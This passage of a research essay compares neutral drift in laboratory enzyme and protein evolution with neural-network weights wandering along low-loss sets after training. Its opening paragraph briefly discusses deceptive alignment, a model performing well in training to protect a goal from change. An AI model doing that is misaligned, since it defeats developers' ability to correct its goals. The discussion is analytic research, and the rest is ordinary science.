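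A goal would only have to last until training stops, though. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and a tenfold cut slows movement along the floor about a hundredfold, so a goal present by then could survive. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described another possibility, called deceptive alignment. A model that understood its training and wanted to keep its goal would have a reason to perform well. This would remove most of the pressure that the slope of the training loss puts on the goal, but gradient noise could still change it. If the model fitted every example perfectly, the noise would disappear too and the goal would stay, but the wandering that could have led the network to that goal would also have stopped.

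## Laboratory evolution: what neutral change makes available

Biologists can select a molecule to keep performing one task for many generations while it accumulates mutations, then select it for a second task. If the mutations have brought it closer to the second task, it should improve faster than a molecule selected for that task from the start. The first stage resembles continued training at constant loss, because selection acts only on performance of the original task and the molecule can otherwise change freely.

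The mutated molecules may only be more varied, they may adapt faster to the second task, or they may reach a level of performance that they would never have reached without the earlier mutations. Only the third outcome would correspond to a network reaching a goal that descent alone would miss.

### When variation counts as cryptic

Paaby and Gibson (2016), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, base the idea of cryptic variation on conditional neutrality, meaning that a variant affects a trait only in certain environments or with certain versions of other genes. Duveau and Félix (2012), in *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation*, also require the variation to be present in the population before the environment or genetic background changes. Without this requirement, a new trait could come from a new mutation.

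Genetic variants often have effects only under certain conditions. Paaby and Gibson cite work on nematode worms that found 308 places in the genome where a variant influenced the activity of distant genes. At 59 per cent of them, the influence appeared only at certain temperatures.

Whether a variant passes as neutral depends on how sensitive the test is. In *Applying neutral drift to the directed molecular evolution of a β-glucuronidase*, Smith, Hale and Neylon (2011) kept only bacterial colonies that the enzyme turned deep blue. Some of the mutant enzymes that passed had about a twentieth of the normal efficiency when the researchers purified and measured them.

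### A ribozyme with a new substrate

Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, evolved two populations of a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. This ribozyme cuts a short strand of RNA and joins part of it to itself. In each of ten generations, they introduced about one mutation per molecule and copied only the molecules that still performed the reaction. One population evolved in the presence of a chemical that destabilises RNA folds. By the tenth generation, more than 99 per cent of the sampled molecules carried at least one mutation, but neither population's activity had measurably changed.

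The researchers then supplied a strand that the original ribozyme cuts less well, with a sulphur atom in place of an oxygen atom at the bond to be cut. They selected both drifted lines and a control line from the starting population for activity on the new strand. After five generations, when the gap was widest, activity had risen about eight times as fast in one drifted line as in the control, and six times as fast in the other.

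Much of the gain in the second drifted line came from a combination of four mutations, called Azo*, that more than doubles the speed of the new reaction. No sampled molecule had all four at the end of the neutral stage, but many in that line already had two or three. In the control line, none had three and well under 1 per cent had two. A molecule with three of the mutations needed only one more to complete Azo*, while most of the control population needed several. At the mutation rate of the second stage, one particular change of letter happens in roughly one molecule in 3,000 per generation, and two particular changes at once in about one in nine million.

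In the other drifted line, the most successful genotype made up 31 per cent of the population by the eighth generation, but it could perform the reaction only when other, active ribozymes were present.

The experiment is good evidence that the drifted lines adapted faster, though there were only two of them and one control. It is not evidence that drift made a new genotype reachable, because by the eighth generation Azo* had also appeared in three sampled molecules from the control line, and the control population as a whole was moving towards it. One of the four mutations also reduced the original activity by about a third on its own, so parts of the route to Azo* were not strictly neutral.

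### Side activities of drifting enzymes

Many enzymes weakly speed up reactions other than their main one. These side activities are a common starting point for new functions, and drift can change them while selection acts only on the main reaction. Bloom, Romero and colleagues (2007) measured the size of these changes in *Neutral genetic drift can alter promiscuous protein functions, potentially aiding functional evolution*. Working in Frances Arnold's group at the California Institute of Technology, they used P450 BM3, a bacterial enzyme that adds oxygen to other molecules. In each generation they discarded any mutant that converted less than 75 per cent as much of one test substance as the parent did. All the others had an equal chance of continuing, so no mutation could spread by improving the enzyme.

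They tested 34 of the resulting enzymes, which had four amino-acid changes on average, on five other substances. Several had almost four times the parent's activity on at least one substance, while the activity of others had fallen by a similar factor. For three of the five substances, gains and losses were about equally common. Most of the variation was a rise or fall in activity on all the substances, and a smaller part was a shift in preference from one chemical family to another. Drift changed activity in no particular direction and by less than direct selection, which had raised new activities in the same enzyme 10 to 40 times.

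Bloom and colleagues showed diversity and a possible head start, but they did not test for faster adaptation, because they did not select any of these enzymes for a new task. Dan Tawfik's group in Israel ran that test with TEM-1, an enzyme that protects bacteria from the antibiotic ampicillin. Repeated rounds of mutation and selection for ampicillin resistance alone made the enzyme evolve resistance to a second antibiotic, cefotaxime, more quickly, as Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020) recount in *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*.

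Drift can also help or harm indirectly, by changing a protein's stability. Mutations that give an enzyme a new activity often weaken its fold, and a barely stable protein can't tolerate them. Arnold's group found that a more stable version of P450 BM3 could tolerate such mutations, which made more new functions accessible even though the extra stability provided none itself.

Larger experiments of this kind tend to mix drift with adaptation. In *Scalable continuous evolution for the generation of diverse enzyme variants*, Rix, Watkins-Dulaney and colleagues (2020) put the gene for an enzyme that makes the amino acid tryptophan into yeast, on a piece of DNA that mutates very fast. The yeast needed the enzyme to grow. All six large cultures adapted fully, but only four of the twenty small ones did, and the rest stalled. Sixty enzymes from the successful cultures differed from their parents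 by about nine amino acids on average and had a wide range of side activities. But selection had also greatly improved the main activity, and some of that improvement carried over to related substances, so the side activities don't measure what drift alone can do.

### Destinations that depend on the starting point

In 2019, Wagner's group reported an experiment that came closer to showing that neutral change can lead evolution to new outcomes. The researchers let some populations of a yellow fluorescent protein, but not others, accumulate mutations while selection kept them yellow. They then selected all the populations for green light. The populations without accumulated variation converged on similar sequences, while those with it evolved more varied sequences and higher fitness, and their replicates climbed different peaks of the fitness landscape.

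The stored mutations had this effect because they allowed useful mutations to occur in more orders. A change that would have been harmful as a first step became useful once another mutation was in place, even if the other had been neutral or slightly harmful when it arose. The control populations might have reached the same peaks with more time, but selection alone will not move a population to a peak if every first step towards it lowers fitness.

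In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019) found a clear case of such a blocked first step. They started with four related bacterial enzymes that break down antibiotics about equally well, and selected them for another reaction, which all four already performed weakly. After two rounds, VIM2's activity, which had started highest, had increased only 4-fold, while NDM1's had increased 210-fold and EBL1's 310-fold.

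The researchers took NDM1 and VIM2 through eight more rounds, until neither improved further. NDM1 started with about a quarter of VIM2's activity and finished with about 28 times VIM2's activity. In total, NDM1's activity increased about 3,600-fold, compared with 35-fold for VIM2. The two enzymes accumulated 13 and 15 mutations, with none in common.

Much of the difference comes from a single position. Replacing the amino acid at position 93 with a smaller one raised NDM1's activity about 25-fold but cut VIM2's to a third. Several of NDM1's later mutations helped only after this one, so VIM2 could not follow the same route. VIM2 was at least as stable as NDM1 throughout, so stability does not explain the difference.

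The cause therefore lies in differences between the two enzymes that hardly affect their normal work. Those differences evolved in nature over a long time, and we cannot be sure that all of them arose by drift. Baier and colleagues also could not run replicate lineages to the end. However, they repeated the first round with three new sets of mutants per enzyme and mostly found useful mutations at the same positions, which makes it less likely that the two enzymes diverged by luck in that round. The experiment also shows that an enzyme's present activity can be a poor guide to how much selection can improve it.

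### When accumulated variation does not help

Zheng and colleagues found that the most diverse populations of the yellow protein adapted slowest, so diversity alone is not enough for fast adaptation. In the first stage, which lasted four rounds, they kept either the brightest fifth of the cells, every cell that glowed, or every cell regardless of brightness, with four populations under each regime. They then selected all twelve populations for green light, keeping only the greenest 0.01 per cent of cells each time.

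Weak selection had left more genetic diversity than strong selection, but the strongly selected populations turned green faster. Only two mutations shift the colour from yellow to green. At the end of the first stage, neither was more common in the strongly selected populations than in the weakly selected ones, and one was rarer.

The explanation was that the strongly selected proteins were more robust to mutation. Other mutations arise about 400 times as often as the two that change the colour, so a protein that gains one of the two will usually pick up harmful changes as well. Strong selection had favoured mutations that help the protein fold correctly, and a protein that folds well can tolerate more harmful mutations. When the researchers mutated the populations again, the strongly selected ones yielded more cells that were greener than the ancestor, 3.8 times as many as the weakly selected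 ones and 326 times as many as the unselected ones. *Low protein expression enhances phenotypic evolvability by intensifying selection on folding stability* (Karve, Dasmeh and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect when cells made less of a fluorescent protein, which puts its folding under stronger selection.

This does not contradict the 2019 experiment, since all twelve populations had already been through four rounds of mutation and the comparison was between different kinds of stored variation. It shows that a smaller amount of variation in a robust protein can be more useful than a larger amount that includes many harmful mutations. The mutation rate was high, at nearly one amino-acid change per protein per round, and Zheng and colleagues leave open whether strong selection would have the same advantage at lower rates.

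In other cases, drift led to the same mutations as direct selection. Earlier researchers had used direct selection to turn a bacterial enzyme that splits one kind of sugar compound into one that splits another. Four mutations improved the new function more than a hundredfold. Smith and colleagues hoped that drift would reveal better solutions. After four or five rounds of drift, every improved enzyme had a mutation at one of four sites already known from direct selection, and the best improvement was about sixfold. When they recombined several of these enzymes and selected only for the new function, they obtained the same four mutations.

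One of those four mutations damages the original function, so it could not have survived the neutral stage. Any neutral search can accumulate some of the changes needed for a new solution, but not those that break the current task. The same would be true of weights moving along a low-loss set.

A spare gene copy should make such steps possible, because one copy can keep the old function while the other changes. Yolanda Schaerli's group tested this in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* by evolving bacteria with one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reports that the populations with two copies accumulated more mutations and became more diverse, but did not consistently evolve a new colour faster. Often one copy stopped working before it could acquire a new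 function.

Drift may also be too slow for a laboratory experiment. In *Shuffling the Neutral Drift of Unspecific Peroxygenase in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, 17 of 30 randomly chosen working clones still produced exactly the parent's protein after three rounds of mutation.

### Release by a changed background

In whole organisms, a change in one gene can expose variation in many others. Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist gave the best-known demonstration in 1998 with fruit flies and Hsp90, a chaperone that helps other proteins fold and stay in working shape. When they weakened Hsp90 with a mutation or a drug, some flies developed deformed wings, eyes, legs or other parts. The type of deformity depended on the strain, which suggests that the strains already differed in hidden ways.

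They then bred from the abnormal flies. The deformities became more common over the generations, and eventually appeared even in flies with normal Hsp90. Selection had brought together enough of the hidden variants to produce the trait without the original disturbance. Hsp90 is sensitive to stress, because heat damages other proteins and increases the demand for it. Rutherford and Lindquist therefore proposed that it acts as a capacitor, storing variation under normal conditions and releasing it under stress. In *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations*, Harrisson, Pavlova and colleagues (2014) list similar effects of Hsp90 in zebrafish and thale cress, but call other examples of capacitors rare.

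Biologists disagree about whether organisms evolved to store variation in this way. Selection favours traits that are useful now, and most of the released traits were deformities. Cells need Hsp90 for everyday protein folding, which is enough to explain why it exists, so the storage may be a by-product. Joanna Masel and Aviv Bergman supported the capacitor idea in 2003 by calculating that selection could maintain a comparable mechanism in yeast if the mechanism released variation only occasionally and the environment changed often enough.

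Theory also suggests that storing hidden variation requires no special mechanism. Hayden and colleagues cite a model by Joachim Hermisson and Günter Wagner in which almost any large disturbance exposes hidden variation if the effects of genes depend on one another or on the environment. In computer simulations from 2003, Bergman and Mark Siegal found that disabling many different genes in a network also exposed it. Similarly, Lee, Coradini and colleagues (2019), in *Layers of Cryptic Genetic Variation Underlie a Yeast Complex Trait*, used three different genetic disturbances to bring out a trait that the yeast strains they crossed normally suppress.

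Another objection is that some of the flies' deformities could have come from new mutations, which would not meet the criterion that the variation must exist beforehand. Valeria Specchia and colleagues reported in 2010 that Hsp90 helps to keep transposons inactive. Transposons are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves into new places and damage genes there. However, new mutations do not easily explain why particular strains kept producing particular deformities, so both new mutations and existing variation may have contributed.

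The by-product explanation seems enough to explain the evidence so far. It also makes hidden variation more widely important, since any organism whose genes interact would have some, whether or not it had evolved a way to store that variation.

### Hidden variation that selection favoured

Cryptic variation can come from selection as well as drift, because a variant that spreads by improving one trait may have a hidden effect on another. Duveau and Félix found an example in the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In every strain, the egg-laying organ, the vulva, normally develops from three of six available cells. A certain damaging mutation in the signalling system reduces that number, much more in the standard laboratory strain than in a wild strain called AB1.

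The researchers traced about half of this difference to a single altered amino acid in the gene *nath-10*. In worms without the damaging mutation, the two versions of the gene produce the same vulva, so the variation is cryptic by the usual criteria. But the laboratory version probably arose after people began to breed the strain, and it affects how many offspring the worms have and how quickly they produce them. Worms with this version beat worms with the other in direct competition under laboratory conditions.

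Selection had therefore spread the variant because of its effect on reproduction, and the hidden change to the vulva came with it. A hidden effect on one trait does not prove that a variant spread by drift. Similarly, a latent disposition in a trained network could be a by-product of descent on the training loss rather than of movement along a flat direction.

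## Reconstructed proteins, comparisons and simulations: tests of constructive neutral evolution

To reconstruct an ancient protein, biologists arrange its modern descendants in a family tree and calculate the ancestral sequence most likely to have produced them all. They then synthesise the gene and put it into a living cell. If a complex system arose neutrally, its simpler ancestor should work just as well. Reconstruction can also show which mutations actually occurred during the protein's evolution, whereas simulations and experiments on modern proteins can show only that a neutral route exists. Estimating how common such routes are requires surveys of many proteins.

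### A proton pump gains a third kind of part

The V-ATPase is a pump that acidifies compartments inside the cell. It includes a ring of proteins that turns as it moves protons across a membrane. In animals and most other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, the ring has two kinds of subunit, one copy of Vma16 and several of Vma3. In fungi, a third kind, Vma11, replaces one copy of Vma3, and the pump fails without it.

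In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012) traced this change using 139 modern sequences. Vma3 and Vma11 descend from one gene, which duplicated before the last common ancestor of all fungi, about 800 million years ago. The researchers rebuilt the protein from before the duplication and its two descendants in the fungal ancestor, then tested all three in yeast that could not grow in high calcium because it lacked some of its own subunits.

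The protein from before the duplication restored growth in yeast without Vma3 and in yeast without Vma11, and partly restored it when both were missing. Together with a reconstructed Vma16, it could replace the whole modern ring. Its two descendants, the ancient Vma3 and the ancient Vma11, could each replace only their own modern version. Yeast that lacked both modern proteins needed both ancient ones to grow fully.

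The rebuilt proteins differed in how they fit together with the other subunits. Finnigan and colleagues fused each protein to one side or the other of Vma16 to fix its position in the ring. The original protein worked on both sides, but each descendant worked on only one. A closed ring has a subunit on each side of Vma16, so it now needed both descendants.

The Vma3 and Vma11 lineages had acquired 25 and 31 amino-acid changes by the time of the fungal ancestor, but one change from each nearly reproduced their split in function. The Vma11 lineage's change at position 15 stopped the original protein from working as Vma3. The Vma3 lineage's change at position 22 greatly reduced the original protein's ability to work as Vma11 but did not eliminate it, so other mutations must have contributed.

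This is strong evidence that the ring became more complex because its parts lost abilities, as in subfunctionalization, and that it needed no new function. It is weaker evidence that the mutations spread by drift, because the change at position 15 also made the original protein better at the work of Vma11. The researchers accept that specialisation may have raised fitness, although they found no sign of a new function. Growth on a plate is too coarse a measure to show whether the mutations were neutral. An advantage of one part in ten thousand would shift the ratio between two strains by only about 1 per cent in 100 generations, yet it would be far from neutral in a population of a million. Long competitions between yeast with the two-part ring and yeast with the three-part ring could rule out larger advantages.

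The same split may have happened more than once. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* identifies at least eight other duplications that resemble the one in fungi. This suggests that the split evolves easily, but selection favouring the result could also explain the repetition.

### Interfaces that become hard to undo

Many proteins work in pairs, called dimers. Steroid hormone receptors, which switch genes on in response to hormones, have formed dimers for 450 million years. Georg Hochberg, Joseph Thornton and colleagues rebuilt ancient receptors to find out why. According to UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity*, pairing made no difference to how the ancient proteins functioned.

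A folded protein usually keeps its hydrophobic (water-repelling) amino acids inside. If a mutation puts one on the surface of a single protein, the protein may become unstable or clump with others, so selection removes the mutation. In a dimer, the surface where the partners meet is hidden from water, so the same mutation does no harm there. Mutations produce hydrophobic amino acids often enough for them to accumulate on this surface. Separating the partners would then expose them all to water, so selection preserves the dimer even if pairing has no other benefit.

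The partner therefore has the same role as CYT-18, the protein whose help allowed introns to lose the ability to cut themselves out. Hochberg and colleagues called the process a hydrophobic ratchet. In a database of hundreds of families of paired proteins, they found that most had surfaces too hydrophobic for an unpaired protein to tolerate.

Dependence of this kind is evidently common, but it does not show that a dimer was useless when it first formed. Hochberg himself said in the Max Planck Society's *Molecular time travel* (2020) that the ratchet also locks in complexes with important functions. A hydrophobic interface therefore does not distinguish neutral dimers from adaptive ones.

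Abrusán and Foguet (2023), in *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes*, looked for other signs that pairing matters to function in 992 dimers that bind smaller molecules. In some, the binding site includes parts of both partners, so pairing clearly matters, while in others each partner has a complete site. If pairing still contributes to the function of the second group, the surface where the partners meet should evolve more slowly than the exposed surface and should change together with the binding site. On this basis, Abrusán and Foguet estimated that pairing probably adds nothing to the biochemical function of about 35 per cent, and perhaps 42 per cent, of the dimers with separate sites and small or medium interfaces.

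That figure may overstate how many dimers are useless, because pairing can have benefits other than improving catalysis. *Cellular location shapes quaternary structure of enzymes* mentions greater stability and regulation of the cell's water balance. To know whether a particular dimer is useful, one would have to separate the partners without exposing a hydrophobic surface and then measure the fitness of the whole organism.

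Drift is stronger in small populations, but comparing species by population size gives constructive neutral evolution little support, because the theory can fit opposite patterns. Abrusán and Foguet note that complexes of identical proteins, unlike many features of genomes, are no more common in species with small populations, and that other researchers took this as a sign of neutrality. Lukeš and colleagues had instead supported the theory by citing the greater complexity of organisms with small populations. The two arguments can both hold if pairing has no effect on fitness while other kinds of complexity are slightly harmful.

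Evolution can still undo some complexes. *Structural plasticity enables evolution and innovation of RuBisCO assemblies* describes reversions from six-part to two-part forms of RuBisCO, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis. The contacts between the pairs in one six-part form include electrically charged amino acids, which are stable in water, and this may be why the ratchet had not made that form irreversible.

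### When two copies of a gene need each other

Suppose a gene makes a protein that pairs with itself, and the gene then duplicates. The cell now makes two proteins, A and B, which can form the dimers AA, AB and BB. While the copies are identical and pair at random, half of all dimers are AB, a quarter are AA and a quarter are BB.

Marchant, Cisneros and colleagues (2019), in *The role of structural pleiotropy and regulatory evolution*, examined 462 pairs of duplicate genes in yeast, including some whose proteins form larger complexes. In 39 per cent of the pairs, at least one protein bound to itself but the two did not bind to each other. In 37 per cent, at least one bound to itself and the two also bound to each other. In 10 per cent, they bound only to each other, and the rest showed neither kind of binding. Rare proteins were harder to detect, so some pairs probably have interactions that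 the tests missed.

The many mixed complexes do not have to be useful. The mixed complex AB uses the same contact surfaces as AA and BB, so a mutation that breaks AB usually damages one of the others too. In simulations by Marchant and colleagues, selection that preserved only AA and BB could also preserve AB. The researchers suggest that the copies can become independent if the cell makes them at different times or sends them to different places.

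Mixed complexes can also become indispensable. Després, Dubé and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compensatory mutations potentiate constructive neutral evolution by gene duplication*, using Fcy1, a yeast enzyme that works as a dimer. According to *Constructive neutral evolution of homodimer to heterodimer transition* (Chou, Houghton and colleagues, 2024), Després's team made nearly every possible single amino-acid change to the enzyme and kept the mutants that no longer worked. They then mated yeast strains so that each cell had two different broken copies, and selected the cells in which the enzyme worked again. At least 207 combinations restored the enzyme's function, and none gave the yeast an advantage over the original enzyme.

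One combination shows how two broken copies can make a working enzyme. Each protein in the dimer has its own active site, where the reaction takes place. The mutation E64V disables the site of the protein that carries it, while M100W disables the site of that protein's partner. A dimer of two E64V proteins or two M100W proteins is therefore inactive. In a mixed dimer, only the M100W protein's site works, because neither mutation disables it. If the cell loses either gene, it can make only inactive dimers.

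The route may still reduce fitness. If the two copies make equal amounts of protein that pair at random, half of the dimers are mixed, and each of these has one working active site out of two. The other dimers have none, so only a quarter of all active sites work. Since duplication doubled the amount of protein, the cell has half the activity it had with a single normal gene, and the second mutation is neutral only if that is enough.

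The experiment shows that many neutral routes to mutual dependence exist, but not how often evolution would take one before a copy was lost. Chou and colleagues point out that *FCY1* has duplicated several times in nature without the copies becoming mutually dependent in any known yeast. In the bacterial experiment reported in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, one of the two copies often quickly stopped working.

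Mutation can also favour mixed dimers without first breaking either copy. Cisneros, Nielly-Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *Mutational biases favor complexity increases in protein interaction networks after gene duplication*, simulated the duplication of 104 dimers with known structures. They calculated how each possible single amino-acid change would affect folding and binding in each dimer. In 50 separate runs, they then let the two copies accumulate 200 mutations. Selection acted only on the total activity of the dimers, and all three types (the mixed dimer and the two made of identical copies) were equally active.

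Mixed dimers started at 50 per cent in every case. By the end, they averaged more than 70 per cent for 66 of the 104 structures, while dimers of identical copies exceeded 70 per cent for only one. At room temperature, the mixed dimer's share rises from 50 to 70 per cent if it binds more strongly than the other two by only 0.5 kilocalories per mole, about a twentieth of a typical binding energy. A difference of 1 kilocalorie per mole raises it to 84 per cent.

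A mutation in A occurs twice in AA but only once in AB, so it should affect the binding of AB about half as much. In the simulations, this halving alone did not favour mixed dimers. The trend came from mutations that harmed AB slightly less than half as much as they harmed AA, or helped AB slightly more than half as much as they helped AA. Structures with more of these mutations available ended with more mixed dimers.

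The trend was weaker for the 37 highest-quality structures, and weaker again when mutations could change how much of each protein the cell made. It could reverse if the mixed dimers were less active than the others. The simulations therefore suggest that the bias is common among proteins, but not that it usually determines how they evolve. Mixed dimers can also predominate before both copies become necessary, because one copy may still pair with itself if the other is lost.

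In haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, the mixed complex has an advantage. Its two kinds of subunit cooperate, so binding one oxygen molecule makes it easier to bind the next. Cisneros and colleagues note that complexes with only one kind of subunit do this only to a limited extent. An adaptive explanation predicts such a benefit, but the mixed form could also have arisen neutrally and become useful later. To tell which happened, researchers would have to test the first mixed form as it was before later mutations improved it.

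### Complexity in simulated gene regulation

Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off by binding to nearby DNA. Bacterial genes usually respond to few of them, while the genes of animals, plants and fungi respond to many. Chapel and de Boer (2026), in *Evolutionary Simulations Reveal Role for Genomic Recombination*, tested whether sexual reproduction could explain the difference. Sex combines genes from two parents, so a gene might receive a transcription factor that does not suit it. Control by many factors could reduce the effect of such a mismatch.

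The researchers simulated populations of 1,000 individuals for a million generations. Each individual had 20 transcription factors and 200 other genes, and its fitness depended on how close the activity of those genes was to target levels. Mutations changed how strongly each factor bound to each gene. Their measure of complexity was near 0 if a single factor controlled a gene and 1 if all factors bound to it equally.

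Complexity levelled off at about 0.55 with or without sexual reproduction, and whether or not the target levels changed over time. Chapel and de Boer then removed selection, so every individual had the same chance of reproducing. Complexity reached the same level, and sooner than in matched populations under selection in a constant environment.

They attribute this to the very large number of combinations of binding strengths that produce nearly the same gene activity. Selection excludes relatively few of these combinations, so populations drift among the rest and usually end up with a typical degree of complexity. Selection also slows the drift by removing many mutations. Populations that started above 0.55 became simpler, so the process was not a ratchet that only adds connections.

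The plateau probably reflects the range of binding strengths that the model allows. If a gene's 20 binding strengths were random and spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the complexity measure would average about 0.58. A different range would give a different plateau. The simulations therefore show that complex regulation can arise without selection, but they cannot show that this happened in real organisms or explain why bacteria differ from animals. They also treat the factors as interchangeable, whereas some real factors respond to particular signals and cannot easily replace one another.

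The simulations tested the adaptive alternative, that complexity protects against the mixing of genes. If this were right, sexual populations should have become more complex, and more complex individuals should have been more robust to mutations. Sexual populations became more robust but no more complex, and complexity explained less than 1.4 per cent of the variation in robustness.

Similarly, a neural network whose weights diffused evenly over a low-loss set would tend to acquire whatever properties are common in that set.

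### How often human gene copies compensate for each other

Duplicate genes provide spare capacity only while one copy can make up for the loss of the other. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans*, measured how often this happens by disabling 678 pairs of related genes in two human cell lines. They counted a pair as compensating if losing both genes harmed the cells more than expected from the two separate losses. Forty-two pairs (6.2 per cent) compensated in at least one cell line, but only 12 did in both.

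Shen and colleagues combined these results with four earlier screens, which brought the number of cell lines to 19. In a single line, a median of 3.6 per cent of duplicate pairs compensated for each other, compared with 1.7 per cent of random pairs of human genes in other surveys. Across ten cell lines, 10 to 14 per cent of pairs compensated in at least one. Only about 2 per cent did so broadly, and the share was similar for old and young duplicates. They also cite screens in yeast and worms in which many old pairs still compensated for each other, some more than 100 million years after they separated.

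These figures measure redundancy, not mutual dependence. Once both copies are necessary, losing either one is harmful, and the pair may no longer meet the test's criterion for compensation. A low rate could therefore mean that the copies in many pairs have come to depend on each other, that they have taken on different jobs, or that the cells tested do not need them.

The partial loss of activity that Stoltzfus described could have preserved the oldest compensating pairs without any benefit, but Shen and colleagues emphasise selection. Selection may preserve a shared function because the part of the protein that performs it also does something only one copy can do, or because the cell needs the combined output of both copies.

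Some young pairs provide more specific evidence for selection. Cells sometimes copy a gene's RNA back into DNA and insert the copy elsewhere in the genome. Duplicates that arose this way from genes on the X chromosome are unusually common among the pairs that compensate broadly. The X chromosome shuts down while sperm develop, so a copy on another chromosome can keep an essential gene working. This benefit explains why the excess involves the X chromosome in particular, whereas a general tendency for duplicates to drift into dependence would not.

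## Training runs continued after the loss has levelled off

A neural network that keeps training after its loss has levelled off is the closest artificial counterpart to a population on a neutral network. The comparison holds fully only if the weights keep moving, the movement is undirected, and the neural network's behaviour changes on inputs outside the training data. Experiments have shown each condition separately, but apparently not all three in the same run.

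### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Weights can travel far at constant loss only if the low-loss set is connected over long distances, and two 2018 papers found that it often is. Timur Garipov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, and Felix Draxler and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, joined separately trained networks by bent or curved paths along which the loss stayed nearly constant. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), Benton, Maddox and colleagues found low-loss regions with several dimensions that connect many such networks.

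A straight line between two networks usually crosses a barrier, where the loss is higher than at either end. Often the barrier exists only because the two networks have their units in a different order. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x with two ReLU units whose incoming weights are 1 and −1. A second network with the same units in the opposite order computes the same function, but halfway between the two networks both incoming weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. Swapping the second network's units removes the barrier.

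Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering units would remove the barrier between most wide networks trained with SGD. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues confirmed this for some image classifiers, but, according to *BUMP* (2026), only for very wide networks with a particular kind of normalisation. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that making networks very wide can be enough without reordering. After they adjusted the confidence of the halfway network's predictions, the barrier for a ResNet-20 classifier 32 times wider than usual was 0.09 without reordering and 0.17 with it.

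Transformers have further symmetries, because the signal that passes between their layers can also rotate. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, accounted for these rotations. For two small GPT-2-type language models, the barrier was 4.35 without alignment, 1.58 with reordering alone and 0.41 with rotations as well. For small image transformers, the corresponding barriers were 1.69, 0.45 and zero. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, added one bend to the path between small language models and reduced the barrier to between 0.01 and 0.06 on five collections of text. Such a path ends at a reordered or rotated version of the second network, which computes the same function as the original.

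Small networks can have separate low-loss sets. Zhang and colleagues constructed a task where each of a network's two hidden units has to fit different examples. The optimisers AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and Muon tend to reach solutions that divide the examples differently, and every path between the two solutions passes through a loss of at least one half.

The training method also affects how high the barriers are. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four kinds of small network on handwritten digits. Solutions found by SGD tended to have lower barriers between them than solutions found by a noise-free method that uses the curvature of the loss.

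### Paths to a different behaviour

A low-loss path is of little interest here if every network on it behaves the same way. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) looked for paths between networks that solve a task by different means. They added a small box to photographs from ten classes, placing it in a position that indicated the class. Networks trained on these marked photographs relied on the box, whereas networks trained on unmarked ones ignored it. Both did well on marked photographs, but only the networks that relied on the box failed when its position was random.

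Lubana and colleagues found curved paths between the two kinds of network along which performance on marked photographs stayed high. Straight paths crossed a barrier, even after the researchers had reordered the units. The curved paths are a realistic version of the line *a* + *b* = 1 in the model of dogs and snow, and they are good evidence that a flat path can lead to different behaviour. However, the researchers already had the networks at both ends and optimised the path between them. SGD is not given an endpoint, and the experiment does not show that it would follow such a path.

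Differences of this kind also arise without any deliberate change to the data. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja and colleagues compared text classifiers fine-tuned on the same examples. The classifiers fell into clusters. Loss stayed low along the straight line between the weights of two classifiers in the same cluster, but rose along the line between classifiers in different clusters. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifiers in one cluster mostly ignored word order on unusual sentences, while those in another relied on shortcuts based on grammar.

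Further training may not move a network from one strategy to another. As *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) recounts, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues found in 2020 that copies of a partly trained network stayed connected by a straight low-loss line after training on different random batches. Lubana and colleagues took networks that relied on a box in the photograph to identify its class, and fine-tuned them on 2,500 unmarked photographs with a small learning rate. One of these networks classified 76 per cent of unmarked photographs correctly. But when the researchers replaced the photograph behind the box, the network still gave the class the box indicated 90 per cent of the time. The new training data no longer rewarded using the box, but did not penalise it either.

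### How far the weights travel

In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five image classifiers whose performance had converged and trained them for ten more passes through the data. The weights changed by about the same amount at every step, and their distance from the starting point kept growing. After k steps, the squared distance was roughly proportional to k^c, where c is a constant.

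In ordinary diffusion, c is 1, so 100 times as many steps move the weights 10 times as far. With c = 0.5 they would move about 3 times as far, and with c = 1.5 about 32 times. Movement in a constant direction would give c = 2. In tests with ResNet-18, the learning rate, batch size and momentum could each move c away from 1. A higher learning rate made the steps longer but lowered c, because later steps more often reversed earlier ones.

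The distance can keep growing even if the weights are not moving along a low-loss set. Kunin and colleagues explain the growth by modelling the loss as a bowl whose curvature varies by direction. The gradient noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature, so directions of zero curvature have no noise. The weights swing back and forth in the curved directions, quickly in some and very slowly in others, and the slow swings keep increasing the total distance for a long time. The model correctly predicted how the length of each step varied with the learning rate, batch size and momentum, which suggests that the networks stayed in one basin.

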